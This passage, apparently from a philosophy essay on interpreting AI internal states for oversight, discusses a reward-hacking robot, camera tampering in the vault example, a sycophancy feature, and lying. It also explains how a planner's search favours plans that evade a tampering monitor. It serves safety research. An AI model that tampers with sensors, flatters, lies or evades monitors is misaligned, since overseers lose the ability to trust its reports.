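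Goals are harder to read off because we have to work them out together with beliefs. Chalmers mentions the principle that, roughly, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Suppose the strawberry robot props up the photograph. It may want points and know how to get them, or it may want strawberries and mistake the photograph for a full bucket. The act fits both explanations, so we need separate evidence about what the robot takes the photograph to be, such as whether it tries to pick a strawberry out of it.

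Chalmers also considers the view that content depends on a system's surroundings as well as its internal states. He suggests that interpreters could often use *narrow content*, which depends on internal states alone, and log "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". This loses little in the case of water. In the vault, however, a description such as "whatever makes the camera show a diamond" is also true of a good fake, so a log that used it would leave out whether the diamond was real, which is what people wanted to know. A predictor would do better if its description also covered how the diamond responds to being moved or weighed.

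### What different tasks need

Some oversight of AI systems does not require a theory of what their states represent. Chalmers discusses a study in which researchers broke down the activity of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that a model can flatter people without having a concept of flattery, so the feature may not represent sycophancy. People could still use it to detect sycophancy, as long as the conversations resemble those on which they tested it.

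Such an alarm becomes less reliable when something searches for ways past it. Suppose the vault's planner considers a million plans, of which a thousand tamper with the camera, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of those, leaving ten. If tampering guarantees perfect footage while honest plans always carry some risk of a bad picture, those ten get the highest scores. The planner therefore chooses one of them, even though the monitor would still catch 99 per cent of tampering plans picked at random.

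| Task | Distinction that matters | Is a reliable correlate enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Flag flattery in ordinary conversations | Flattering or not | Yes, while conversations stay similar |
| Catch familiar kinds of camera tampering | Known trick or no trick | Yes, unless a search favours plans that evade it |
| Learn whether the diamond is there when nobody can check | Diamond or footage | No |
| Predict an agent's behaviour where reward and outcome conflict | Reward or outcome | Only if tests have covered such conflicts |
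| Tell a lie from a mistake | What the system takes to be so, or what it tells people | No |

Demski thinks that for eliciting latent knowledge, the raw information is plausibly what we care about. In one sense he is right, because the diamond's owner would want to know that it was gone, whatever the predictor's states are about. But those states can be decoded in many ways, and the direct translator and the human simulator agree wherever people can check. Choosing between them when the camera has been hacked requires a reason to prefer one reading, and more information doesn't provide one.

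A false answer is a lie only if it conflicts with what the system itself believes, so overseers have to interpret both the answer and the internal state to detect a lie. Demski notes that lies are awkward for his own theory, since a liar doesn't choose words to fit the world. He suggests that words get their meaning from a whole community's efforts to keep its language accurate. That could settle what an AI system's answers mean even where the contents of its internal states are unclear, in which case the internal states would be harder to interpret than the answers.

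None of these tasks needs content as exact as philosophers sometimes ask for. Engineers have to know whether a state is about the diamond or the footage of it, because a thief could take the diamond while the footage still shows it in place. They don't need to know whether the state is about the diamond or the carbon atoms that make it up, because the two can't be stolen separately.
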